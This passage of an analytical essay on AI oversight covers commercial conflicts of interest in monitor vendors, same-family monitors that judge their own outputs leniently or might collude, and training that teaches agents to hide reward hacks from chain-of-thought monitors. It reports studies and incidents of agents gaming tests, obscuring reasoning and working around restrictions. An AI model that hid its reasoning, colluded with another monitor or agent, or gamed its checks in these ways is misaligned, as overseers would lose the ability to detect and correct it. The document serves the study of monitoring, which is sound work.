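| Credit ratings | AI monitoring | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
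| Agency and its analysts | Vendor and its model | Good for the vendor's decisions, poor for a single verdict |
| Issuer | Operator | Good when the agent's misconduct hurts outsiders |
| Rating fee | Subscription or usage fee | Good if the operator can easily leave |
| Advice and other services | Agents or other software from the same vendor | Good, and the conflict may be larger |
| Shareholder with stakes in issuers | Investor in both vendor and operator | Plausible but indirect |
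| Investors who read the rating | Usually the operator's own staff | Poor |

The operator is the hardest party to place in the comparison with credit ratings. A bank that monitors an agent to protect its own accounts is buying information for its own use, much as an investor buys a rating. If the agent advises the bank's customers, the bank is closer to an issuer, since it pays for an assessment of conduct that could harm someone else. Even a bank protecting its own accounts might prefer a monitor that raises fewer flags if it has to report them to a regulator, for the same reason that an insurer might welcome a generous rating on a bond it wants to own.

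Having an outsider pay for the monitor does not guarantee neutrality either. If an insurer pays and can refuse a claim whenever the operator ignored a flag, the insurer gains from a monitor that flags too much, like the client in the experiment who had bet against the company.

A vendor that charges by the transcript earns the same whether or not it flags anything, so the pressure comes only when the contract is up for renewal. A vendor that charged by the flag would have a reason to raise false alarms. A three-year contract that the operator can't cancel would weaken both the pressure, for a while, and the vendor's reason to improve the monitor.

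Shared ownership would matter if an investment fund held 16% of a monitoring vendor and a large stake in a bank that uses its product. The fund wouldn't need to ask for anything, because the vendor's managers could see its holdings in public filings. The tie is closer still when an operator builds its own monitor, as OpenAI does, because one company is then both supplier and customer. Regulators have treated the bond-market equivalent strictly. When Security Pacific Bank proposed to buy the rating agency Duff and Phelps in 1984, the Federal Reserve Board ruled that the agency would have to stop issuing public ratings, since the bank would in effect be rating its own borrowers.

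### When one vendor sells the agent and the monitor

Suppose an operator pays a vendor $2 million a year for an agent and another $100,000 for the monitor that watches it. Each genuine flag is a complaint about the vendor's main product. If a stricter monitor made the operator just 5 percentage points more likely to drop the agent, the vendor's expected loss would be

0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000 a year,

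which is everything it earns from the monitor.

The conflict is sharper than the one in India, because this vendor is judging something it made, while the Indian agencies sold advice to issuers whose debt they rated. Since 2009, the SEC has forbidden the equivalent in credit ratings, where an agency may not rate a financial product that someone developed in consultation with it. Baghai and Becker question how much the rule changes in practice, because it's hard to separate forbidden advice from ordinary feedback during the rating process. A similar rule for monitors could have a clearer boundary, at least where the vendor sells the agent under its own name.

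There is a respectable case for buying the agent and its monitor from the same vendor. The vendor knows how its agent tends to fail, it can learn from incidents at every customer, and a public scandal could cost it far more than one contract. This gives it a strong reason to discover misconduct, but a weaker reason to tell the customer. The vendor could use a strict monitor internally to help its engineers fix the agent, but ship a milder one to the customer, and each decision might look sensible to the team that made it.

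Putting the monitor in a separate division probably wouldn't be enough, since the bias in India appeared despite firewalls. Buying the monitor from a competitor that also sells agents would create a different conflict. The competitor would profit from the opposite error, because each false alarm would give the operator a reason to switch to its agents.

### Testing a model that has no career

A frozen monitor, whose model and instructions stay fixed, has no pay or career that could depend on its verdicts. If nothing in its input identifies the customer, the customer's payments can't sway its verdict on a transcript. Payment can still affect how the vendor trains the monitor, which settings it ships and when it releases a new version. Moody's reportedly had to replace a group of analysts to introduce a laxer method, but a monitor vendor can introduce one through an update, which may reach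 every customer on the same day.

Such an update is also much easier to detect than a change in an agency's standards. No one can ask S&P's analysts of 1973 to rate a bond from 1975, which is why Jiang and colleagues needed Moody's as a benchmark. An operator or regulator can simply run the old and new monitors on the same planted cases of misconduct. Take an invented test with 500 cases, of which the old version catches 400 and the new one 375:

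| | New version catches | New version misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version catches | 365 | 35 | 400 |
| Old version misses | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 375 | 125 | 500 |

The versions disagree on 45 cases. If they were equally good, those cases should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 35 to 10 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tests. The vendor doesn't need to keep the old version running if someone saved its verdicts.

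The test can be misleading if the vendor knows the cases, because the vendor can then train the new version to catch those and little else. The test also needs harmless transcripts, to show whether the new version raises far fewer false alarms.

Secrecy is a more serious difference between the two markets. Economists could compare Moody's with S&P because both agencies published ratings of the same bonds. They could link ratings to side payments in India because a regulator forced the agencies to disclose their customers. A monitor's flags usually go only to the operator, which may run a single monitor and has no duty to publish what it pays. An outside researcher therefore couldn't repeat these studies on monitors, and Mandel's argument that public scrutiny disciplines the agencies is much weaker for monitors.

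Even public ratings don't protect every reader equally. Herpfer and Maturana found that the banks that made the original loans charged for the risk of inflated ratings. The interest spread was about 6% higher where downgrades would be one standard deviation more costly. Investors who later bought the loans demanded much less compensation for that risk. Someone who knows only that an operator has a monitor, and has never seen one of its flags, is worse informed than those investors were.

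### Which findings carry over

The evidence on side business seems to transfer best to AI monitoring, because it concerns the commercial ties of a company that sells judgements. A vendor that sells both the agent and the monitor has stronger ties to its customer than most of the Indian agencies had. The finding that agencies hesitate over costly downgrades should also apply to any vendor whose staff review flags before passing them on, since those staff have jobs and clients to protect. That finding applies to the model itself only through the vendor's choices about training and updates.

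S&P's switch supports the narrower claim that changing who pays a rater can change its ratings. It doesn't show that a monitor paid for by the operator would miss more than one paid for by someone else, because raters who work for investors seem to favour their own clients. The ownership results are only suggestive, since they rest mainly on one agency and two shareholders, and there are no defaults to show that the favourable ratings were wrong.

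The magnitudes found for credit ratings don't carry over to monitoring. A bias of 0.3 notches has no equivalent in catch rates, and a vendor's bias could be larger or zero. Somebody could measure that bias by adapting Baghai and Becker's design. A vendor that sells both agents and monitors will usually have some monitoring customers who use its agent and others who use a rival's. A regulator could run the monitor, exactly as the vendor supplied it to each group, on the same planted cases and check whether it catches fewer of them for customers who also bought the vendor's agent.

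## Using a monitor from the same model family as the agent

An operator that develops its own models will usually monitor its agents with one of them, and often with the agent's own model or a close relative. A model family is a line of models from one developer, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models, and its members tend to share training data and methods. Even if the operator wants a strict monitor, one from the agent's family might go too easy on the agent, for any of four reasons:

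- **Self-preference.** A model may rate its own output, or a relative's, more highly than it deserves.
- **Self-attribution.** A model may excuse an action because the conversation presents it as something the model itself has just done.
- **Shared blind spots.** The monitor may fail to recognise the same harms that the agent failed to recognise, without favouring anyone.
- **Deliberate cooperation.** The monitor may recognise misconduct and withhold the flag to protect another copy of itself.

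Researchers have measured self-preference and self-attribution in some detail. They know much less about shared blind spots, and deliberate cooperation between an agent and its monitor is still mostly a hypothesis.

### When the monitor seems to be the author

The cheapest way to monitor an agent is to ask the same model about its work in the same conversation, because the model can reuse computation it has already done. For example, after a coding agent writes a patch, the operator can ask it how risky the patch is. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how this arrangement affects the model's judgment, using ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

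The model rated the same action in three formats. In the baseline, the action appeared in a user message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply. In the last two formats, the layout of the conversation alone implied that the model was the author.

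The main tests covered code and computer use. For code correctness, models wrote patches for software issues that a weaker model had failed to fix, and each project's own tests showed which patches worked. For code risk, Khullar and colleagues planted comments in the code, disguised as notes from a maintainer, that encouraged the models to write insecure patches. They kept only the cases in which a model followed the comment, so a good monitor should have flagged every one. The computer-use tests included 200 scenarios, half involving phishing or scam emails, and a simulated company in which the agent could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

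Models tended to rate the same action as safer or more correct when it seemed to be their own. In one setting, this made a monitor five times more likely to approve a patch that followed a planted instruction. Some ratings reversed. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common.

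For code correctness, Khullar and colleagues could also check the ratings against whether each patch worked. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. A perfect monitor scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. A model that rated its own patches scored 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. This means the broken patch got the higher rating in about 1 of 100 comparisons in a new conversation, but in about 11 of 100 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The score fell mostly because ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones.

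An operator could easily miss this when it tests a monitor. It is convenient to collect one set of transcripts and run every candidate monitor on it, and those transcripts often come from other models or from people. When Khullar and colleagues presented another model's patches as the monitor's own work, the score stayed at 0.99 in both formats. An operator that relied on this test might choose the follow-up question to save money, then get a score of 0.92 or 0.89 in deployment.

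It would probably set the threshold wrongly too. Suppose flagging every patch with a risk score of 6 or more works best on the collected transcripts. If the monitor scores the agent's own insecure patches three points lower in deployment, a patch that should get an 8 gets a 5, and nobody reviews it.

Telling a model who had written a patch made little difference to its rating, typically less than half a point out of 10. The bias was much stronger when the model had actually written the code, which suggests that models recognise their own work in some way. But in the 200 computer-use scenarios, ratings shifted even though the models had not produced the actions. Letting one model reason more before its verdict did not consistently help.

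The remedy is to have the monitor read the transcript in a new conversation. OpenAI's March 2026 monitor, which reviewed interactions after they had finished, presumably avoided most of this bias. In the code-correctness test, using the same model did no visible harm when it reviewed its patch in a new conversation. The tasks were short and simple, though, and Khullar and colleagues say they don't know how much the bias matters over long agent runs. A regulator could reasonably ask an operator to use new conversations and to test the monitor on transcripts from its own agent, while leaving the choice of monitor to the operator.

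### How much models favour their own answers

Even in a new conversation, a model might give higher ratings to answers written the way it would write them. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's own answers may deserve the higher ratings, so researchers need an independent measure of quality.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings. Nine models answered 596 prompts and graded all 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and factual correctness. Three trained people graded each answer on the same scales. A regression then estimated how far each judge departed from the human view:

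judge's score = *a* + (*b* × human score) + self-bias + family bias + error

The term *a* accounts for how strict or lenient the judge is overall, and *b* measures how closely its scores follow the human scores. The self-bias term applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family-bias term applies only to answers from other models in its family.

The GPT judges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, graded its own answers more harshly than other models' answers. GPT and Claude judges also favoured answers from other models in their own families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small. Average scores mostly fell between 0.90 and 1, and self-bias was roughly the size of a 0.02 gap between two strong models. A gap that size can change which model ranks first,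 but it would seldom change whether a monitor flags a transcript unless many transcripts score close to the threshold. The judges were also grading summaries and answers to ordinary questions, since Spiliopoulou and colleagues had left out potentially harmful prompts.

Tasks with checkable answers give a more reliable measure of quality. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on maths, factual questions and code. Stronger models preferred their own answers more often, mostly because those answers were right. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was correct, the largest Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was right about 97% of the time when it preferred its own.

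But the same model still chose its own answer 86% of the time when that answer was wrong and the other was right. That figure is more relevant to monitoring, because a monitor is meant to catch cases where the agent has gone wrong.

Even the 86% may be weak evidence of favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem may be unable to tell which answer is correct, whoever wrote it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same problem and measuring how much the judge's preference changed.

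In their version of the maths test, the largest Qwen model gave its own wrong answers an average 54% chance of being the better one. It gave other models' wrong answers about 34%, so only 20 percentage points could be self-preference, and that estimate rests on 20 problems. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for about 90% of apparent self-preference. GPT-4 rated its own inferior news summaries below other models' inferior summaries. The remaining 10% was spread unevenly, and several larger models still clearly favoured their own answers. For the more subjective tasks, other language models had decided which answer was better, so those results are less certain.

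The two studies also had different results on whether reasoning before judging helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often if they reasoned at length first. Roytburg and colleagues found that, with the control in place, step-by-step reasoning helped some models but made several Qwen models worse.

These results make self-preference look less serious than it did in the early studies, but they don't make a same-family monitor much safer. An operator needs correct verdicts, and a monitor that can't solve the problem it is judging can be as wrong as a biased one. Switching to an unrelated model would not help if that model couldn't solve the problem either.

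The test closest to monitoring is *CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 graded models' responses to 500 prompts that carried some risk to children. A comparison of failure rates under different judges showed no strong tendency for judges to favor their own family, but a regression on 7,489 individual verdicts found a modest one. The regression adjusted for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate. It found that the odds of a judge calling a response unacceptable were about 30% lower when the response came from the judge's own family (coefficient −0.350, odds ratio about 0.70).

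If the same reduction applied to a monitor that would otherwise catch 80% of misconduct, its odds of catching a case would fall from 4 to about 2.8, and its catch rate to about 74%. An operator would lose about as much by picking the most lenient of the five monitors in the earlier example. This is only a rough guide, because the regression averages over good and bad responses. The regression also covered responses from five models, so every same-family verdict was a model grading its own response. Krishna-Kumar and colleagues therefore can't show whether one Claude model judges another leniently.

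### Monitors that miss the same cases

An impartial monitor can still miss what the agent missed. Suppose a coding agent uploads a customer's file to a public site because it doesn't recognise the file as private. A second copy of the model may make the same mistake when it reads the transcript. Shared blind spots probably matter less when the agent's chain of thought explicitly describes a plan to cheat, since the monitor only has to read the plan.

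They also limit what an operator gains from adding a second monitor. Suppose each of two monitors misses 20% of misconduct, and a flag from either one is enough to bring in a reviewer. The pair misses a case only if both monitors miss it. If their errors are independent, the chance of that is

0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04, or 4%.

If they miss exactly the same cases, the second monitor catches nothing new and the pair still misses 20%. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is 0.04 + 0.16*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their misses. The table applies this formula to the invented month with 50 cases of misconduct.

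| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss | Cases missed out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 6 |
| 0.75 | 16% | 8 |
| 1 | 20% | 10 |

Even models from different developers are unlikely to have completely uncorrelated errors, because some misconduct is so well hidden that most monitors would miss it, and because developers train their models on much of the same public text. A monitor from another family should reduce the correlation, but it probably won't remove it.

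None of the studies above measured this correlation for misconduct by agents. An operator or regulator could measure it by running both monitors on the same planted cases. If each monitor misses 100 of 500 cases and their errors are independent, both will miss about 20 of the same cases. If both miss the same 60, the correlation is 0.5 and the pair misses 12% of all cases.

The same test could show whether a weaker monitor from another family would be a better partner. If the weaker monitor missed 40% of cases, but its errors were independent of the first monitor's, the pair would miss 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of cases. That is fewer than the 12% missed by two related monitors, although the weaker monitor would look like a poor choice on its own.

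### Why OpenAI uses its strongest model

Deliberate cooperation would be harder to detect than a shared blind spot, because a monitor that was protecting other copies of itself might recognise a planted case as a test and flag it honestly. Leniency alone wouldn't prove cooperation, though. Khullar and colleagues stress that models with no hidden plan can produce failures that look like collusion, so an operator that has ruled out scheming could still have a lenient monitor.

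When an OpenAI researcher publicly shared the company's work on its March 2026 monitor, a reader asked why OpenAI was using its latest model to monitor itself. The reader suggested that if the model began to scheme, it could decide not to report its own misconduct.

The researcher agreed that this was a concern and said OpenAI needed to watch for collusion and measure it, but on balance thought it made sense to rely mainly on the most powerful models. One reason was that most of the misbehaviour OpenAI had seen was an obsession with completing the task, or seeming to complete it. The researcher also said OpenAI checked every trajectory several times with different monitors, including older models.

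This is a fair answer for the models OpenAI had at the time. A monitor's task is to report misconduct, so a model obsessed with completing its task has no obvious reason to cover for an agent. But a model obsessed with *seeming* to complete its task could be a worse monitor, because it might give a plausible verdict without working through the difficult parts of a transcript. OpenAI also reported finding no scheming, but this evidence is partly circular because the company had searched largely with the monitor whose reliability was in question.

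Using an older OpenAI model as the monitor gives some protection against a flaw that is new in the latest model, but less against one that the whole family shares. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that OpenAI's smaller models are distilled from its larger ones, which means they learn from the larger models' outputs and might pick up their misalignment.

OpenAI had already caught agents calling other versions of themselves to get around restrictions, though this falls well short of a monitor agreeing to keep quiet. When asked how OpenAI tested its monitor against deliberate evasion, the researcher said an agent would first have to devise an attack, and monitors should currently be able to see that planning in its chain of thought. The researcher also called adversarial testing of the monitor a high priority.

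An operator could check for cooperation between the agent and its monitor by running a sample of real transcripts through an unrelated model and having people read the cases where the two monitors disagree. This can work even if the unrelated model isn't the better monitor, as long as it catches some of what the usual monitor did not flag.

### Requiring a different model

A regulator could turn this precaution into a rule that an agent's monitor must come from another family. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a legal scheme that could implement such a rule. Each AI system would be registered as a legal object and tied to an identified legal person, such as a company. What the agent may do would be governed by "smart legal instruments", which are legal terms that software evaluates while the agent is running. The instrument for a bank's payment agent could,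 for instance, block any large payment that a monitor from a different family had not reviewed.

Software could easily check that two registered models have different names or developers, but it would be harder to check that they are unrelated. A vendor's own-brand monitor might run on the agent's model. A developer might train a new model on an older model's outputs, or an operator might train an outside model on its agent's verdicts until the two made similar mistakes. A rule could instead limit how many planted cases the agent's model and the monitor both miss. That would come closer to the rule's purpose, but someone would have to repeat the test whenever either model changed.

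Even a perfectly effective rule against same-family monitors would not make the monitor's supplier independent of the operator. For example, a bank could comply and still pick the most lenient of several unrelated models, then withhold the agent's chain of thought from it.

If a regulator instead designated an older model from the agent's own family, the bank could no longer pick a lenient monitor, but the agent and the monitor might overlook the same harms. To address both problems, a regulator would have to control which model is used as the monitor and test whether its errors overlap with the agent's.

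## When one operator trains both the agent and the monitor

An operator who chooses a good monitor can still ruin it by using its flags to change the agent. Suppose an agent commits 100 violations in a month, the monitor flags 80 of them, and the operator retrains the agent to avoid flags. The agent stops committing 60 of those 80 violations but continues the other 20 in a form the monitor no longer detects.

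| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 100 | 40 |
| Flagged | 80 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 40 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 0% |

The agent does behave better, with violations down 60%, from 100 to 40. But the monitor no longer flags any, so undetected violations have doubled from 20 to 40. The operator can't tell from the flag count how much the agent has improved. The count would also be zero if the agent had stopped all 80 violations that the monitor used to flag, leaving 20 undetected, or if it had stopped none, leaving all 100 undetected.

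Testing the monitor on old cases wouldn't reveal the problem, because the monitor hasn't changed and would still catch 80 out of 100 violations in last month's transcripts. Planted cases give a fair estimate of the catch rate only if they resemble the agent's current behavior.

An operator can get into this position by penalising the agent during training for each flag, patching the agent until the flags stop, or deploying the version that draws the fewest flags. The operator can also retrain the monitor on verdicts from its own reviewers. Only retraining the monitor falls under the six powers described earlier. The other three methods require only control of the agent, which an operator keeps even when a regulator has designated the monitor.

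### Penalising the agent for flags

In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another language model, rewards the agent by scoring each of its attempts at a task. The most direct way to train against a monitor is to subtract points from that score whenever the monitor flags the attempt.

Suppose a coding task is worth 1 point and the agent solves it honestly 40% of the time, so honest work earns 0.4 points on average. A shortcut that fools the tests always earns the point, but training subtracts 1 point if the monitor flags it, leaving 0. This penalty steers the agent away from flagged shortcuts. But if the agent ever happens to try a shortcut that the monitor misses, it keeps the full point, and training will favour that shortcut over honest work. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know about the monitor or intend to deceive anyone.

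In 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that penalising a model for visible bad reasoning can teach it to hide the reasoning and keep misbehaving. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, show how far this can go in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They trained it on short Python problems to pass the tests it could see while evading a monitor that read its chain of thought. They then used hidden tests to check whether each solution worked.

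In the version Anwar and colleagues studied, 86.3% of solutions were hacks, and the monitor caught 1.4% of them. It also flagged 2.9% of the solutions that weren't hacks. Out of 1,000 solutions, the monitor would flag about 12 of the 863 hacks and raise about 4 false alarms. An operator who saw only those 16 flags might well think the model rarely hacked. The researchers set out to produce such a model and picked a version that hid its failures well, so these figures show how bad the problem can get but are little guide to how common it is.

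They then tried to repair the model with a reward for informative reasoning. For each problem, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by a solution. The reward compares a solution's probability after its own chain of thought with its average probability across all the chains for that problem. If these probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3, the reward is log(0.8 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.98, before an adjustment for length. If the solution is equally probable after every chain, the reward is zero. The reward is calculated without a monitor, so it gives the model no hints about what a particular monitor looks for.

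The full method also limits how much the solutions that follow from a given chain of thought may change. Without this limit, the model could earn the reward by giving its words private meanings.

| Version of the model | Hacks per 1,000 solutions | Hacks caught | Other solutions flagged | Hacks missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 863 | 1.4% | 2.9% | about 851 |
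| Repaired without the limit | 107 | 54.5% | 20.1% | about 49 |
| Repaired with the limit | 266 | 37.4% | 3.9% | about 167 |

The repair without the limit left the fewest hacks, but that model actually solved only about 21% of the problems, compared with 49% for the full method. Even after the full repair, the monitor missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining hacks. The damage seems partly reversible, at least in a small model on short problems.

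Keeping the monitor out of the reward helps, but the agent's reasoning can still become less informative. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports that a monitor's accuracy on mathematics and formal proofs dropped sharply when the reward depended only on the task. Adding a reward from the monitor made the problem worse in all three settings tested. By contrast, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that reinforcement learning at the scale of current frontier models doesn't appear to degrade monitorability meaningfully.

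### Patching the agent and choosing among versions

An operator that never puts flags into the reward may still respond to each one by rewriting a prompt, adding training examples or tightening permissions, then keep the changes that reduce the number of flags. Some of those changes remove the cause of the misconduct, while others only hide it from the monitor. If three in four changes remove the cause, an operator that continues until all 80 flags are gone ends up with 20 newly hidden violations, as in the opening example.

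Patching is probably less dangerous than a reward penalty, because people make far fewer changes than a training run does and can read the transcripts to check whether a patch fixed the cause. They are less likely to check once the flags have stopped and the team has moved on.

OpenAI built new evaluations from the failures it had observed in the long-running model it paused in 2026. It also used what it had learned to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its developers intend. To test its new monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But these incidents were among those that had prompted the new safeguards, so the replay gives little idea of how the safeguards would handle an unfamiliar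 failure.

The blogger thezvi credits OpenAI with pausing the model but objects that it treated the symptoms. Part of the fix was to make the model better at remembering instructions, and he doubts that forgetting was the underlying problem, since the model had knowingly worked around restrictions to finish its tasks. He says an operator that patches one marginal issue after another is "sitting on a time bomb". The replay is reassuring in one respect, because it shows that the patches had not simply taught the model to hide its misconduct. The model still attempted misconduct, and the monitor still detected most of it.

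Operators also choose among versions of an agent, such as copies saved at different stages of training. Suppose two versions do the same month of work.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 50 | 100 |
| Catch rate | 80% | 30% |
| Flags | 40 | 30 |
| Violations missed | 10 | 70 |

An operator that chooses an agent by flag count deploys version B, even though it commits twice as many violations. This is monitor shopping in reverse, because the operator keeps the same monitor and selects an agent whose misconduct the monitor detects poorly.

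Using the monitor to choose among finished versions of an agent still puts much less pressure on it than training against it does. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* illustrates the difference with Bob, who is looking for a French speaker. If Bob stops strangers and asks them to translate a phrase, the first person who manages it probably speaks French. If he instead advertises £1,000,000 for anyone who can say the phrase, people who speak no French will look it up, and a correct answer will no longer be evidence that someone speaks the language. Likewise, a monitor's verdict is better evidence about an agent that has had no chance to adapt to the monitor.

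The same post concedes that this may not help much if well-behaved models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only about a 2% chance of being aligned. An operator that trains a new version after every failure also loses much of the advantage, because each test result begins to shape the next candidate.

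### Retraining the monitor on the operator's verdicts

When an operator's reviewers open flagged transcripts, they usually record whether each flag was genuine. Those records are convenient training data for the next version of the monitor. The reviewers know which odd-looking commands are routine in their company, so a monitor trained on their judgments should send them fewer false alarms.

When one operator trains both the agent and the monitor, its own verdicts on flagged behavior determine what the monitor treats as misconduct. Suppose a bank's sales agent keeps telling customers that a loan offer is about to expire when it isn't. The monitor flags these messages, but the bank's reviewers mark the flags as false alarms because the sales team considers the messages normal persuasion. After retraining on those verdicts, the monitor lets such messages through, even though nobody told it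 to ignore the deception of customers.

Reviewers can also disagree in good faith about many cases. *Misalignment classifiers* points out that a wrong answer can be a deception or a mistake, depending on the agent that gave it. Other cases are clearer, such as an agent tampering with the program that scores its work. A reviewer who gives the agent the benefit of the doubt in unclear cases may be right each time, but the monitor learns the same leniency from those judgments.

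Researchers don't seem to have measured how much this weakens a monitor, so the size of the effect is a guess. In the invented month from the first section, the monitor caught 40 of 50 violations. If reviewers marked 10 of those 40 as false alarms and the monitor learned to pass cases like them, it would catch 30 in the next such month, or 60%. A second round with the same error rate would lower the catch rate to 45%. The monitor's verdicts would match the reviewers' more often each round, so any score based on the reviewers' verdicts would improve as the monitor got worse.

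Training the monitor only on verdicts about flagged cases also pushes it toward flagging less. Reviewers can correct false alarms, but they never see the violations the monitor missed, so it doesn't learn to catch them. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged activity would help. At OpenAI, according to NDTV Profit, a random 5% of the activity that passes the first layer of classifiers gets further review. But that reviewer is another model, and any violation it also misses stays hidden.

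A sample of this size would also find few of the missed cases in the invented month. The monitor left 9,562 transcripts unflagged, 10 of which contained misconduct. A 5% sample is about 478 transcripts, more than the number of flags the reviewers already had to read, and there is a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that it would contain none of the 10. Random samples are more useful for checking dismissed flags. An independent reviewer who reread a random 40 of the 408 dismissed flags, 10 of which were genuine, would have roughly a two-in-three chance of finding at least one genuine case.

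### Keeping reasoning away from the grader

OpenAI addresses the problem with penalties by separating the grader, which affects the reward, from the monitor, which alerts people. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines, published on 29 September 2026. They recommend that automated graders not see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade monitors that read it. Under the guidelines, graders should still penalise attempts to exploit the training environment. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and OpenAI presents them as current best practice that it expects to revise.

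Training that neither rewards nor penalizes a model's reasoning should be less likely to make that reasoning misleading. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that the chain of thought may then include things that training rewards the model for leaving out of its outputs, such as an intent to misbehave.

This separation blocks the direct penalty, but the operator can still patch and select versions. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's monitors read the available reasoning, and their flags help OpenAI decide whether to modify or pause a training run. Ignoring such flags would be reckless, but each time OpenAI modifies a run and the number of flags falls, someone has to find out whether misconduct fell too.

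Even the simple rule about graders has been hard to follow. OpenAI built a system to detect whether training had exposed chains of thought to graders, ran it on past training, and found accidental exposure in several recent models. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the most detailed public assessment of the incident. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking, the model OpenAI used for its March 2026 monitor.

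OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial harm, for two main reasons. Seeing the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how well monitors could read the models stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on that measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

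The reviewer mostly agreed and said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the incident had caused. The rest of the concern is about rare statements. Suppose the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down only then. That would involve

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015%

of all trajectories, or 15 in a million. (The review's own figure is ten times higher, apparently through a slip.) Over a long enough run, the model might learn to stop mentioning such goals, and neither of OpenAI's measurements would show it. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed statements of this kind at perhaps 3%. Even then, the model would probably still reveal a harmful plan in its reasoning if it tried to carry one out. Developers would mainly have lost early evidence about its goals.

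An outsider can't easily rule this out, because it depends on how much training took place, which OpenAI treats as commercially sensitive. OpenAI did test how much grading it takes to change a chain of thought, and nearly all of these experiments had more affected samples than any released model had. The reviewer found them compelling for the properties OpenAI measured, but noted that rare remarks about goals might change at a different rate. The reviewer also wrote that OpenAI's post would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed the company had selected its evidence to reassure people. This seems fair, and a regulator would have to apply roughly the same standard to an operator it didn't trust.

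Anthropic made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error went unnoticed throughout the training of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate, smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6. Two leading developers have therefore trained on reasoning by accident, which suggests that a written rule does little to prevent this without an automatic check.

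Redwood's review of OpenAI's analysis also warns against putting too much weight on this one rule. Developers train new models partly on the outputs of older ones, and this may pass on uninformative reasoning. Penalizing a model's outputs can also affect its chain of thought. Either effect could matter more than a small accidental exposure.

### The case for training against a monitor

A flag is information about a fault in the agent, and an operator that refused to use it would leave the fault in place. In the opening example, training prevented 60 violations. Whether that was worth losing the monitor depends on how much good the flags were doing. Let *q* be the share of the harm from a violation that the operator prevents when the monitor flags it. Counting harm in violations, the two situations compare as follows:

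before training: 20 + 80(1 − *q*) = 100 − 80*q*
after training: 40

The two are equal when *q* = 0.75. A monitor that blocks payments before they go out might prevent nearly all the harm from what it flags, and training against it would then double the harm, from about 20 to 40. If the monitor reads transcripts the next day, after the money has gone, *q* is close to zero and training reduces the harm from about 100 to 40. This calculation leaves out the value of flags as a warning about later, more dangerous models, which favours keeping the monitor intact.

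People disagree about whether to train a model against its monitor, and some are unsure. *Should you train against the monitor?* gives a "35% yes" chance that a developer able to deploy only one model should deploy one trained this way. According to the post, the answer depends on how much safety comes from the model's good behaviour and how much from the ability to monitor it, and the balance will probably shift towards good behaviour over time. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* describes detectors as useful for studying ways to remove misalignment, even by training against them, and says this works better the more robust the detector is. That is sensible for research, where nobody has to rely on the resulting model.

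An operator can also use a flag without penalising the agent for it. If the monitor catches an agent cheating on a coding test, engineers can repair the test so that the cheat no longer works. That cheat then earns no reward, even if a monitor would have missed it. OpenAI's September guidelines similarly call for agents and people to clean up training data so that training doesn't reward hacks. Such repairs seem to be the best use of flags, but they work only when the task is at fault.

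### Holding one monitor back

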